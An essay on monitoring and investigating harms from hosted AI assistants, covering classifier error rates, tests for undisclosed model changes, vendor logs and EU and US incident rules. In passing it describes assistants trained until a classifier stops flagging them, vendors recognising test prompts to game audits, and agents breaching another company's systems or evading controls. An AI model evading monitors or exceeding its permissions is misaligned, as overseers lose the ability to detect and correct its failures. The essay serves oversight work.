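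These figures are closer to a measure of exposure, since they count users in a state where a bad answer could do serious damage. They don't show that ChatGPT harmed these people, many of whom would have been in distress without it. OpenAI published much less about the bad answers themselves. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but it gave no starting rate for ordinary conversations, so an outsider can't tell whether the rate fell from 20 percent to 7 percent or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent.

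OpenAI did publish absolute scores from its tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model complied with the company's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous model. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Human judgement adds uncertainty too, since clinicians who rated the same responses agreed on 71 to 77 percent of them.

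The number of users has since grown to more than 900 million a week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and to over a billion, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have published newer estimates of the percentages. MentalHealthBench tests how models respond to realistic conversations, so it can't show how often people have them. Multiplying the 2025 percentages by the 2026 number of users would assume that neither the users nor their reasons for using ChatGPT had changed.

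OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives some general usage data, based on aggregated records from its free and paid individual plans. A regulator studying the dosage fault would need much finer figures, split by subject and version.

### Errors in the classifier

Rare events are hard to count even with a good classifier. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show a sign of distress, and a classifier correctly flags 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the vendor would report 0.235 percent when the true share is 0.15 percent. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

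Reviewers can estimate the false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged conversations. The missed cases are harder to find because, in this example, they are 150 users among nearly a million unflagged ones. Reviewers would have to check about 6,700 users to find one.

Suppose the vendor then replaces the classifier with one that wrongly flags 2 in 1,000 instead of 1. The reported share rises from 0.235 to 0.335 percent. A reader comparing the two figures would think the problem had grown by more than 40 percent, although the users and answers had not changed. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones for this reason.

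The Datalink's researchers encountered a medical version of this error. In an early test of their method, an old whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one that had replaced it, which contradicted earlier studies. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years, which made the newer vaccine look worse by comparison. The researchers got the expected result only after they adjusted for this trend.

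Hosted AI systems may be especially prone to such mistakes because a vendor can change the assistant and the classifier in the same week. If engineers train the classifier to recognise the wording in a batch of complaints, the count may rise just as the fault goes away. The count may also fall because the assistant has learned to fail in ways the classifier can't detect, which can happen when engineers train it until the classifier stops flagging its output.

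A vendor can separate these effects by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations. Any difference must come from the classifiers. The vendor could also relabel all the old conversations with the new classifier, which would make the whole series consistent. But relabeling would interfere with a sequential test already under way. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains that most such tests assume that data already tested will not change. The simplest solution is to use the same classifier throughout each test.

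### Separate trends for harm and use

Outsiders without the vendor's logs can still try to estimate whether a system is becoming more dangerous or only more popular. Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to be counted and T is the timeframe.

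The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. An authoritative count is best, followed by a calculation from partial sources, and then by expert judgement. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together place the problem in one of four categories:

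| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating: investigate urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating: protect those still affected | Receding: continue as before |

A problem is unclassifiable if either trend is too uncertain or too flat to call.

Mengesha and colleagues applied this method to chatbots' bad answers to American users who sought support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent to all of them. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate the share that went badly: 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

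The estimated harm rose from 2.4 million conversations to 4 million, while harm per conversation fell by more than 40 percent, so the problem counts as mitigating. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the harm figures were wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. With those margins, their software gave a weight of 58.6 percent to mitigating, 31.6 percent to unclassifiable and 9.8 percent to escalating.

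The database count of the same harm is much less useful. It was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two general entries, one about OpenAI's statement on users with suicidal thoughts and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The range mostly reflects how a language model turned those two entries into numbers.

The larger estimates may be off by more than their margins. The shares of bad answers come from test conversations that OpenAI picked because they were difficult, so 4 million is probably too high. The direction of the trend is also more believable than its size, because the tests would tend to exaggerate the improvement in newer models if they were built around the failures of older ones.

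Calendar years are also poor measurement periods for a product that changes. Dividing 4 million by 12 million gives a failure rate of 33 percent for 2025, but by these estimates no version had that rate. The rate was 60 percent for seven months and 8 percent by the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. A regulator with access to the vendor's records could avoid this problem by starting a new period whenever the version changed.

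### Who should run the search

Vendors hold the conversations and have an interest in what a search of them finds. A dispute from October 2026 is one example. OpenAI reported that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2 percent of them used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). It also said that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. Some of them would have stopped anyway, so the figure means little without a comparison group.

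The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* came out on the same day. Testers had discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating with ChatGPT from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story, includes OpenAI's reply that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have finished too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI should have records of when each account was linked and when its alerts became active, so an independent reviewer with access to them could probably have settled the dispute quickly.

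There are several ways to give outsiders that access:

| Arrangement | Who sees the conversations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor publishes its own figures | The vendor | It chooses what to count and when to publish |
| Independent researchers search the logs | The vendor and the researchers | More people can read private conversations |
| An auditor checks the vendor's queries | The vendor, and the auditor for a sample | The vendor may leave records out of the sample |
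| Outsiders write the query and the vendor runs it | The vendor | The vendor may run it on incomplete records |

Direct access gives researchers the most freedom to follow up an unexpected result, but people tell chatbots things they would not tell their doctors. The last arrangement, distributed analysis, protects their privacy better, and both the Datalink and Sentinel use it. In the Datalink, a coordinating centre sends the same program to every health plan, which runs it behind its own firewall and returns only the minimum needed for the study. The weekly files contain five to ten variables. Davis thinks keeping them this small was essential, because researchers always want more detail and each addition makes the weekly search slower and more expensive.

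A regulator could send AI vendors a similar program. For each version and each week, it would return the number of questions about children's medicine, the number of answers a fixed classifier flagged as giving a wrong dose, and perhaps the users' age group. Because all vendors would use the same definitions, their rates would be comparable, unlike voluntary figures. This assumes that the vendors still have the conversations.

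The health plans in the Datalink held the data but did not make the vaccines, so they had little reason to hide a reaction. An AI vendor, however, would be searching its own data for faults in its own product, so an auditor would have to confirm that the program ran on all the records. The auditor could, for instance, hold conversations with the assistant from ordinary-looking accounts, save the wrong answers, and check later that the vendor's count included them.

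## Detecting undisclosed changes from outside

Regulators and researchers who can't see a vendor's records can still test its system at regular intervals for changes in behaviour. Even an unexplained change is useful if they can date it. Analysts could count reports from before and after that date separately, and investigators would know that a failure they can't reproduce may have been real before the change.

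### Comparing two samples of answers

If an assistant answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, random token sampling may be the only reason. Matching answers are also weak evidence that the system is unchanged. If the rate of wrong doses rose from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, most pairs of answers would still match. Setting the temperature to zero shows only the most likely answer, which could stay correct despite that rise.

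A better test checks whether two samples of answers come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer is as likely on Tuesday as it was on Monday. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formalizes this as a null hypothesis, P = Q, where P and Q are the distributions of answers from two sources. The sources can be two companies offering the same model, or one system on two dates.

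Long answers rarely match word for word even when nothing has changed, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They then compare the similarity within each sample with the similarity between the samples:

distance = similarity within Monday + similarity within Tuesday − 2 × similarity between the days

Suppose two Monday answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two Tuesday answers, but a Monday answer and a Tuesday answer agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the system had not changed, it would be close to 0.

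With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. They also checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models against the weights Meta had published, and 11 gave a different distribution of answers. When they fine-tuned a model on computer code, the test also detected a change in how it continued Wikipedia passages. A patch that retrains a model on one subject can therefore leave traces in its answers on others.

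### Log probability tracking

Frequent testing can be expensive. The DailyBench project ran exam-style tests on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method.

Some services for software developers return the log probabilities of the likeliest 5 to 20 tokens along with the token the model wrote. A log probability is the logarithm of a probability, so it is 0 for a certainty and more negative for less likely tokens. A written token is a single draw from the distribution, but these numbers reveal part of the distribution itself. They vary slightly between identical requests, so the method still needs repeated samples:

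1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" many times in each of two periods, asking for one token of output.
2. Average each candidate token's log probability within each period. If a response's list omits a token, use the lowest value in that list.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences. The result is the test statistic, S.
4. Pool the responses, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate S. Repeat this many times. The share of random divisions that give an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

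An invented example with three tokens shows the calculation:

| Token | Average in first period | Average in second period | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| "It" | −1.20 | −1.45 | 0.25 |
| "X" | −3.00 | −2.70 | 0.30 |

Here S is 0.60 ÷ 3 = 0.20. If only 4 of 1,000 random divisions gave 0.20 or more, the p-value would be 0.004, strong evidence of a change. The prompt can be a meaningless letter because fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout a model, which slightly shifts its response even to a prompt that simple.

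To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of sampling one model hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
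| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| The test by Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two scores overlap a good deal, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking is its lower cost. It was also more sensitive to small changes, reliably detecting the removal of about 0.1 percent of a model's weights, while the algebra questions required the removal of about 6 percent and the test by Gao and colleagues required half.

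### The field study

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is an address where customers' software can reach a particular model from a particular provider. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only when S was both large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models (which anyone can download) run by third-party hosts. Two others were on Microsoft's Azure and one was on xAI's Grok 4. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

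The study had no ground truth, so nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real or how many changes it missed. The researchers asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said that it made changes regularly. The results are decent evidence that third-party hosts change what they serve without explanation, but they provide very little information about how often the makers of ChatGPT or Claude patch their consumer apps.

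OpenAI's developer interface has offered a label called a system fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 labels. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different labels, even if it referred to a dated version that was supposed to stay fixed. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o produced 129, though log probability tracking had found no change in it between June and December 2025. The two studies covered different months, but many of the differences behind the labels probably have little effect on the output. The label changes too often to be of much use for dating a patch, and OpenAI has since marked it as deprecated.

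### When the vendor hides the probabilities

Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own interface.

In February 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a method that needs only the text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the first word of the answer. A model gives every token a score, and if only two tokens matter, the leader's probability depends on its lead *d* and the temperature *T*:

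probability of the leader = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two tokens are tied for the highest score, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. Suppose a small update raises one token's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only to 51.2 percent, and a tester would need thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3 percent, which a few samples would reveal. If one token had already led by 2 points, its probability at the lower temperature would have been almost 100 percent before and after the update, and the test would not have detected the change.

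To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one first token. They sample the kept prompts 50 times as a reference. Each later check takes three answers to each of five border inputs and compares how often each token appears with the reference. In their benchmark, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while the closest text-only method reached 0.88 for $67.

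Monitoring 53 fairly cheap endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The method fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

A later test uses the model's finished answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose from short lists of options such as numbers, letters or colours. Each model consistently picks some options more often than others, and 250 requests were usually enough to distinguish one model from another, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A check cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in their cost analysis. The test is meant to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model, which is a much bigger change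 than most patches.

### Tests for tool-using agents

Some services return only an agent's action, such as a request to create a calendar entry, with no text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) proposes testing which tool an agent chooses when several would do equally well. The researchers gave models 20 kinds of task, such as sending an email with a choice of Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo, and repeated each 50 times. The pattern of choices distinguished all 630 pairs of models they compared.

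They also added hidden system prompts to five models without changing the weights. The tool test wrongly reported a different model in 1 of 15 trials. The test by Gao and colleagues made this error in 10 trials, and another text-based test made it in 8.

Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the tester wants to know. A customer checking that a reseller provides the right model would want to ignore a new system prompt, but an incident investigator would want to find it, because one added line can cause a failure or hide one. Using both kinds of test could help narrow down the cause. If the text changes but the choice of tools doesn't, a new system prompt is more likely than a new model, though neither test can prove it.

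### What these tests miss

A monitoring alarm shows that something changed, but not what or why. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that repeats a fixed set of prompts every few hours. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the host Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, so an investigator who attributed the alarm to a patch would have been wrong.

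An ordinary test at the 5 percent level, run hourly, would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a system that never changed. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by accumulating evidence across checks, much as the betting test for incident reports does, and setting a new baseline after each alarm. In controlled trials, their monitor detected a new or compressed model at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, although changing the temperature can make a rare failure much rarer or more common.

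These tests can miss a filter that acts on only one topic. Log probability tracking would show no change on the day the vendor installed the filter in the dosage example, because the letter "x" would not trigger it. These tests are best at detecting new weights and worst at detecting the narrow filters that vendors can add within hours of a complaint.

Most of the tests also use the developer interface, while the public uses a chatbot app with its own system prompt and filters. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven vendors that offer both. None disclosed which dated version of its model the chatbot was using, and only Mistral listed chatbot updates in its change log for developers. If a test finds no change through the developer interface, that is therefore weak evidence that the app hasn't changed, as the Claude Code episode showed.

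A vendor could also recognise the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest vendor could match incoming prompts against known test questions, answer those with the advertised model and answer all others with a cheaper one. A test that sends a lone "x" every hour would be easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by sending ordinary-looking questions once each. However, its method compares the answers with those from the tester's own copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models.

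Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some test questions so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a changing set private. If answers to the public questions stay the same while answers to the private ones change, the vendor may have adapted to the test. An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this idea. They trained one model to imitate another's choice of tools on 48 tasks, and it passed the test on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones.

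Testers may face legal obstacles too. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine vendors had terms that could restrict benchmarking. Cohere prohibited it explicitly, while the other five had broader clauses about competing products, which might cover benchmarking.

### A daily panel of questions

A regulator could fill part of this gap with a question panel, a fixed set of questions on subjects where a wrong answer could hurt someone. Testers would ask the questions every day through the consumer app, from accounts with no saved memory, and keep every answer. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar use of fixed questions, where a large enough shift in the answers would require the vendor to update its documentation.

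For the dosage fault, suppose the panel collects 400 answers a day. Half are to questions in the common wording, which the filter catches, and half are to reworded versions.

| | Common wording, 200 answers a day | Rewordings, 200 answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | About 1 wrong dose | About 1 wrong dose |
| After the filter | 200 suggestions to ask a pharmacist | About 1 wrong dose |

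The panel would date the filter to within a day, because every answer to the common wording would change at once. Detecting the filter by counting wrong doses would take much longer, since the common wording would produce none on 37 percent of days even before the filter. The rewordings would have a 95 percent chance of producing another wrong dose within three days, which would show that the fix was narrow.

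The stored answers would also help investigators judge a disputed screenshot. In the earlier calculation, 600 clean answers lowered the probability that a report was true only from 50 to 34 percent, because there was an even chance of a patch. Suppose the panel includes the reported wording, and its answers show no shift between the date of the screenshot and the test. If that reduces the chance of a patch to 5 percent, the same 600 clean answers lower the probability from 50 to about 9 percent.

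For such a panel, 400 answers of 300 tokens each would cost about $1.20 a day through the developer interface. This assumes the September 2026 price that Miao and colleagues list for GPT-6 Sol, $10 per million output tokens. Running the panel through the app would take more work, and a regulator would need separate questions for each subject.

Vendors could train their systems to do well on a panel of test questions they recognised, so some of the questions would have to stay private and change over time. When reports of an unexpected harm arrive, testers can add questions about it the same day, but they will have no answers from before the first complaint to compare with the new ones.

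## What vendors should record and keep

A daily panel of questions can show when an assistant's answers changed. It can't show which version answered a particular parent, how many other parents asked the same question, or whether the old version would repeat the mistake. The vendor can find all of this out if it has kept the right records. Five kinds of record would supply most of what an investigator needs:

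| Record | Question it answers | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version code on every answer | Which configuration produced this answer? | Engineering work on every part of the system | So many codes that none is informative |
| Dated change record | What changed between the answer and the test? | Staff time to describe each change | Attackers learn where to probe |
| Conversation and action logs | What did the user ask, and what did the system do? | Security and storage | Exposure of private conversations |
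| Version shares of use | How many relevant questions did each version handle? | Sorting conversations by subject | Miscounting; loss of commercial secrets |
| Preserved versions | How often does the old version fail? | Keeping old software in working order | Theft or misuse of a model with a known fault |

### Version codes

To make a version code, the vendor's software would list every part of the system that affected an answer, from the weights to the tools, and give each distinct list a short code. It would attach the code to the answer, store it in the log and include it in any copy the user saved. Parents would only need to copy the code, not understand it.

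OpenAI's system fingerprint was an attempt at this, but it changed too often to be useful. A code with separate numbers for the model, the system prompt and the set of filters, such as the invented M14-P203-F88, would work better. When the vendor in the dosage example installed its filter, only the last number would have changed, and analysts could still have grouped all the reports about model 14. Small differences between servers could go in the log instead of the code.

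The code has to describe the model that answered, not the one the customer requested, or it will mislead people in the same way as DeepSeek's redirected requests. Vendors would also need to take care with small experiments, because if only 40 accounts receive a version, anyone who sees its code knows the user has one of those 40 accounts.

AI agents also act on other people's systems, and the people affected may never see the agent's output. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that governments require more reliable agent attribution, which means identifying which agent did something. If each action carried a code, a company whose website an agent had misused could ask the right vendor for the matching log.

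### Change records

Each entry in the change record should state which part of the system changed, why, which apps and what share of users were affected, and when the change began and ended, to the minute. The record should cover every layer of the system, because a one-line edit to a system prompt can matter as much as a new model. An investigator who tried and failed on 12 April to reproduce a user's complaint about forgetfulness in Claude Code would have seen at once from such a record that Anthropic had fixed a memory bug two days earlier.

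Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping the organisational background, including the safeguards in place, the risks the company had assumed, and who approved a change. When someone at xAI bypassed the review process at 3:15 in the morning, an empty approval field would have indicated that nobody had approved the change.

Most software companies already record their releases internally, so the extra work is mainly to describe each change clearly enough for an outsider to understand. Details that would help attackers, such as exact filter rules, could go in a confidential version for investigators.

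### Logs of conversations and agents' actions

A conversation log should contain the text along with any files, saved memory and search results the system used. An agent's log has to contain more. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a security blog post, points out that ordinary program logs don't show what the model saw, why it chose a tool, or whose authority it acted under. Darinor recommends recording these in the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its actions, because everything passes through it. The reason for choosing a tool will often remain uncertain, since a model's written explanation may not match what drove its decision.

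Text is cheap to store. If an assistant handles a billion conversations a day, with 10 kilobytes of text in each, six months of them would fill about 1,800 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost roughly $36,000 a month, which is trivial for a company of that size. Images, recordings and long agent runs would cost more.

Reading the logs is much harder than storing them. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test because there is so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Unread logs are still worth keeping because an investigator can search them once a complaint has shown what to look for.

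A vendor may need to search its logs months after an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company did not detect until late September. A vendor that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left to examine. According to Darinor, OpenAI's developer interface keeps logs for 30 days by default and stores nothing for customers with zero-retention terms. A hospital that chose those terms to protect its patients would have to keep its own logs.

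### Version shares of use

The vendor should count the conversations on each broad subject, such as children's medicine, for each day and version. Regulators need these counts to calculate the rate of wrong answers, or to judge whether one version attracts more than its share of complaints. The counts contain far less private information than the conversations, but the vendor should still combine very small groups to protect privacy. The vendor should also record which classifier sorted the conversations, because a new classifier can create a false trend. If vendors consider their usage figures a commercial secret, a regulator could accept them in confidence.

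### Versions that still run

Storing an old model costs little. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or about $20 a month at the same price. A hundred versions built on the same weights can share one copy, with each new system prompt adding only a few kilobytes. Generating 3,200 answers of 300 tokens each to a short question would cost less than $10 at GPT-6 Sol's September price, but loading a retired model onto suitable hardware and paying the engineers would add much more.

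Keeping the saved version working is the difficult part. Old filters may depend on software that the vendor has replaced, and a new kind of chip may do the arithmetic slightly differently. The vendor should therefore save the surrounding software too, run a fixed set of conversations when it retires the version, and repeat them every few months to check that the distribution of answers hasn't shifted. It can't preserve the live web, so reruns have to use the recorded search results.

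A preserved version may give dangerous dosing advice or help people make weapons. The vendor should keep it off the public service and let investigators send it questions without giving them the weights.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An investigator who relies on a vendor's log needs some assurance that nobody has edited it. One common method uses a hash, a short code that software computes from a piece of text. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from the record and the previous hash:

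hash of record 500 = H(record 500 + hash of record 499)

If each log record's hash is computed from its contents and the previous record's hash, editing record 500 means that its hash and all later ones no longer match. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source program that keeps agents' logs this way and lets customers check them.

A vendor that controls the whole chain could still edit an old record and recompute every hash after it. If the vendor sent the latest hash to a regulator every day, changes to anything recorded before the last deposit would be detectable, and the regulator would learn nothing about the conversations. Agents should not have permission to write to the stored log, since it may be evidence against them.

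A hash chain can't show that a record was true when the vendor wrote it, or that the vendor recorded every conversation, so auditors would still need their own test conversations.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. A general assistant that parents happen to ask about medicine probably doesn't count as high-risk under the Act.

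According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the system's version. A regulator could reasonably argue that a log without version numbers can't help identify a modification, but the article doesn't state this explicitly.

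Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, this covers only logs under the provider's control. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system, and the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* includes the same limit on control. The limit matters for hosted systems because an employer that uses a vendor's recruitment tool through a website may control hardly any logs. None of the three articles requires anyone to keep a working copy of an old version.

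The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 73(6) comes closest to protecting evidence from a patch. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, however, it may not perform an investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes", according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. Although this article is in a different chapter from the logging duties, it also covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the postponed dates.

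The Commission issued draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises it as barring providers from altering the system during the investigation without telling the authorities, if the change could affect later analysis. On that reading, a provider doesn't need permission for an urgent fix and can make it as soon as it has notified the authorities.

The rule's wording leaves two gaps. It restricts investigations that alter the system, so a provider could argue that an emergency patch is a corrective action and isn't covered. It also applies to the investigation that follows a report, so a provider that patched the system on the first afternoon and reported the incident a week later might not have broken the rule, although the evidence would be just as hard to recover. Even if the provider notifies the authority before patching, the authority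 can't replay the old version unless the provider keeps it.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, which the European Commission's draft guidelines (*Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, 2025) do not. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, and must keep all related documentation for at least five years. That is a generous period, but nobody can rerun the conversation from documents alone.

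### American guidance and a proposal for stricter rules

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The agencies add that some of the practices may also suit companies that deploy agents. The guidance covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets past its operator's controls, so a chatbot giving the wrong drug dose would not qualify.

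The fifth of the ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and the sixth is to mitigate and shut down the unwanted activity. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) presents these as consecutive steps ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's term for advanced AI). But a company shouldn't follow the order so literally that it lets an agent keep breaking into its computers while staff finish copying files. The agencies want companies to apply the practices continuously, and they also recommend mechanisms that can rapidly block or terminate an agent.

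According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agent did. To stop agents from coordinating without permission, the agencies suggest single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning a fresh computing environment for each task. This could make that reconstruction harder, because a company that discards the environment afterwards also loses the evidence in it unless it copies the logs elsewhere first.

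GovAI wants governments to specify what data the developers of the most advanced models must preserve. It wrote its brief partly in response to an incident in which OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The limited, voluntary investigation that followed produced some concrete lessons but left important questions open. A legal requirement would help because companies have a reason to keep less than investigators need. As Hoefer points out, a candid record of what failed and what engineers knew is also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. If the law requires the same records from every vendor, careful vendors aren't put at a disadvantage by keeping them.

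### Patching without losing the evidence

Computer-security teams have long had to choose between stopping an attack and preserving evidence of it. *Incident Response*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, describes destroying evidence to stop the damage as the most common mistake in the field. Switching off a compromised computer erases its working memory, which may hold the attacker's programs and encryption keys. The notes recommend isolating the machine from the network, copying the data that will disappear soonest, and only then removing the attacker.

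Chinese rules from January 2023 on AI-generated media require providers to remove illegal or harmful synthetic content, preserve records and report the incident in good time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

A sensible rule for a hosted AI system would be to store the old version and the affected logs, then patch immediately. This is easier than for a car or a medical device, where a repair may alter the only specimen. A vendor can copy a model exactly and send users to the patched version while keeping the old one out of use.

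The dosage example shows how quickly the vendor would have to work. If parents asked the question 600,000 times in three weeks, the assistant would give about 140 wrong doses a day, or six an hour. Delaying the filter by ten minutes would lead to about one more wrong dose, and delaying it by a day while engineers looked for the old settings and lawyers discussed what to keep would lead to about 140 more.

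The vendor therefore has to prepare. If it never overwrites a version and already logs each answer with a code, it can preserve the evidence in seconds by marking the relevant files so that nobody deletes them. Engineers would then copy anything that might soon change, such as the assistant's memory of the parent's family, and install the filter. They would add the patch to the change record and notify the authorities where the law requires it.

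A vendor without this preparation should patch a dangerous fault first and accept that some evidence will be lost. The rule should require the vendor to explain the loss and fix the gap in its record-keeping. Otherwise, lack of time could become a routine excuse. If an agent is still doing damage, the vendor can cut the agent's network access and pause it, then copy its environment before deleting anything.

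Companies that build products on another vendor's model can't preserve all the evidence themselves. A pharmacy chain might keep its own system prompt and filters for years, but it can't store model weights it never had. The company that runs the model must therefore be responsible for preserving it, and the pharmacy chain needs a way to ask it to do so.

### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

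The personal details that can make a conversation log useful to an investigator also make it dangerous to keep. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and often mention others who never agreed to it. Removing names offers only limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from data that companies have aggregated or pseudonymised (by replacing names with codes).

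European data-protection law requires data minimisation: a company should collect and keep only the personal data its purpose requires. People can also ask a company to erase their data. That right has exceptions, including data the company needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim, so a preservation duty written into law would give vendors stronger grounds for keeping data than a voluntary policy would. The blog datenschutz notizen describes the AI Act's six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but that minimum would be a weak justification for keeping everything indefinitely.

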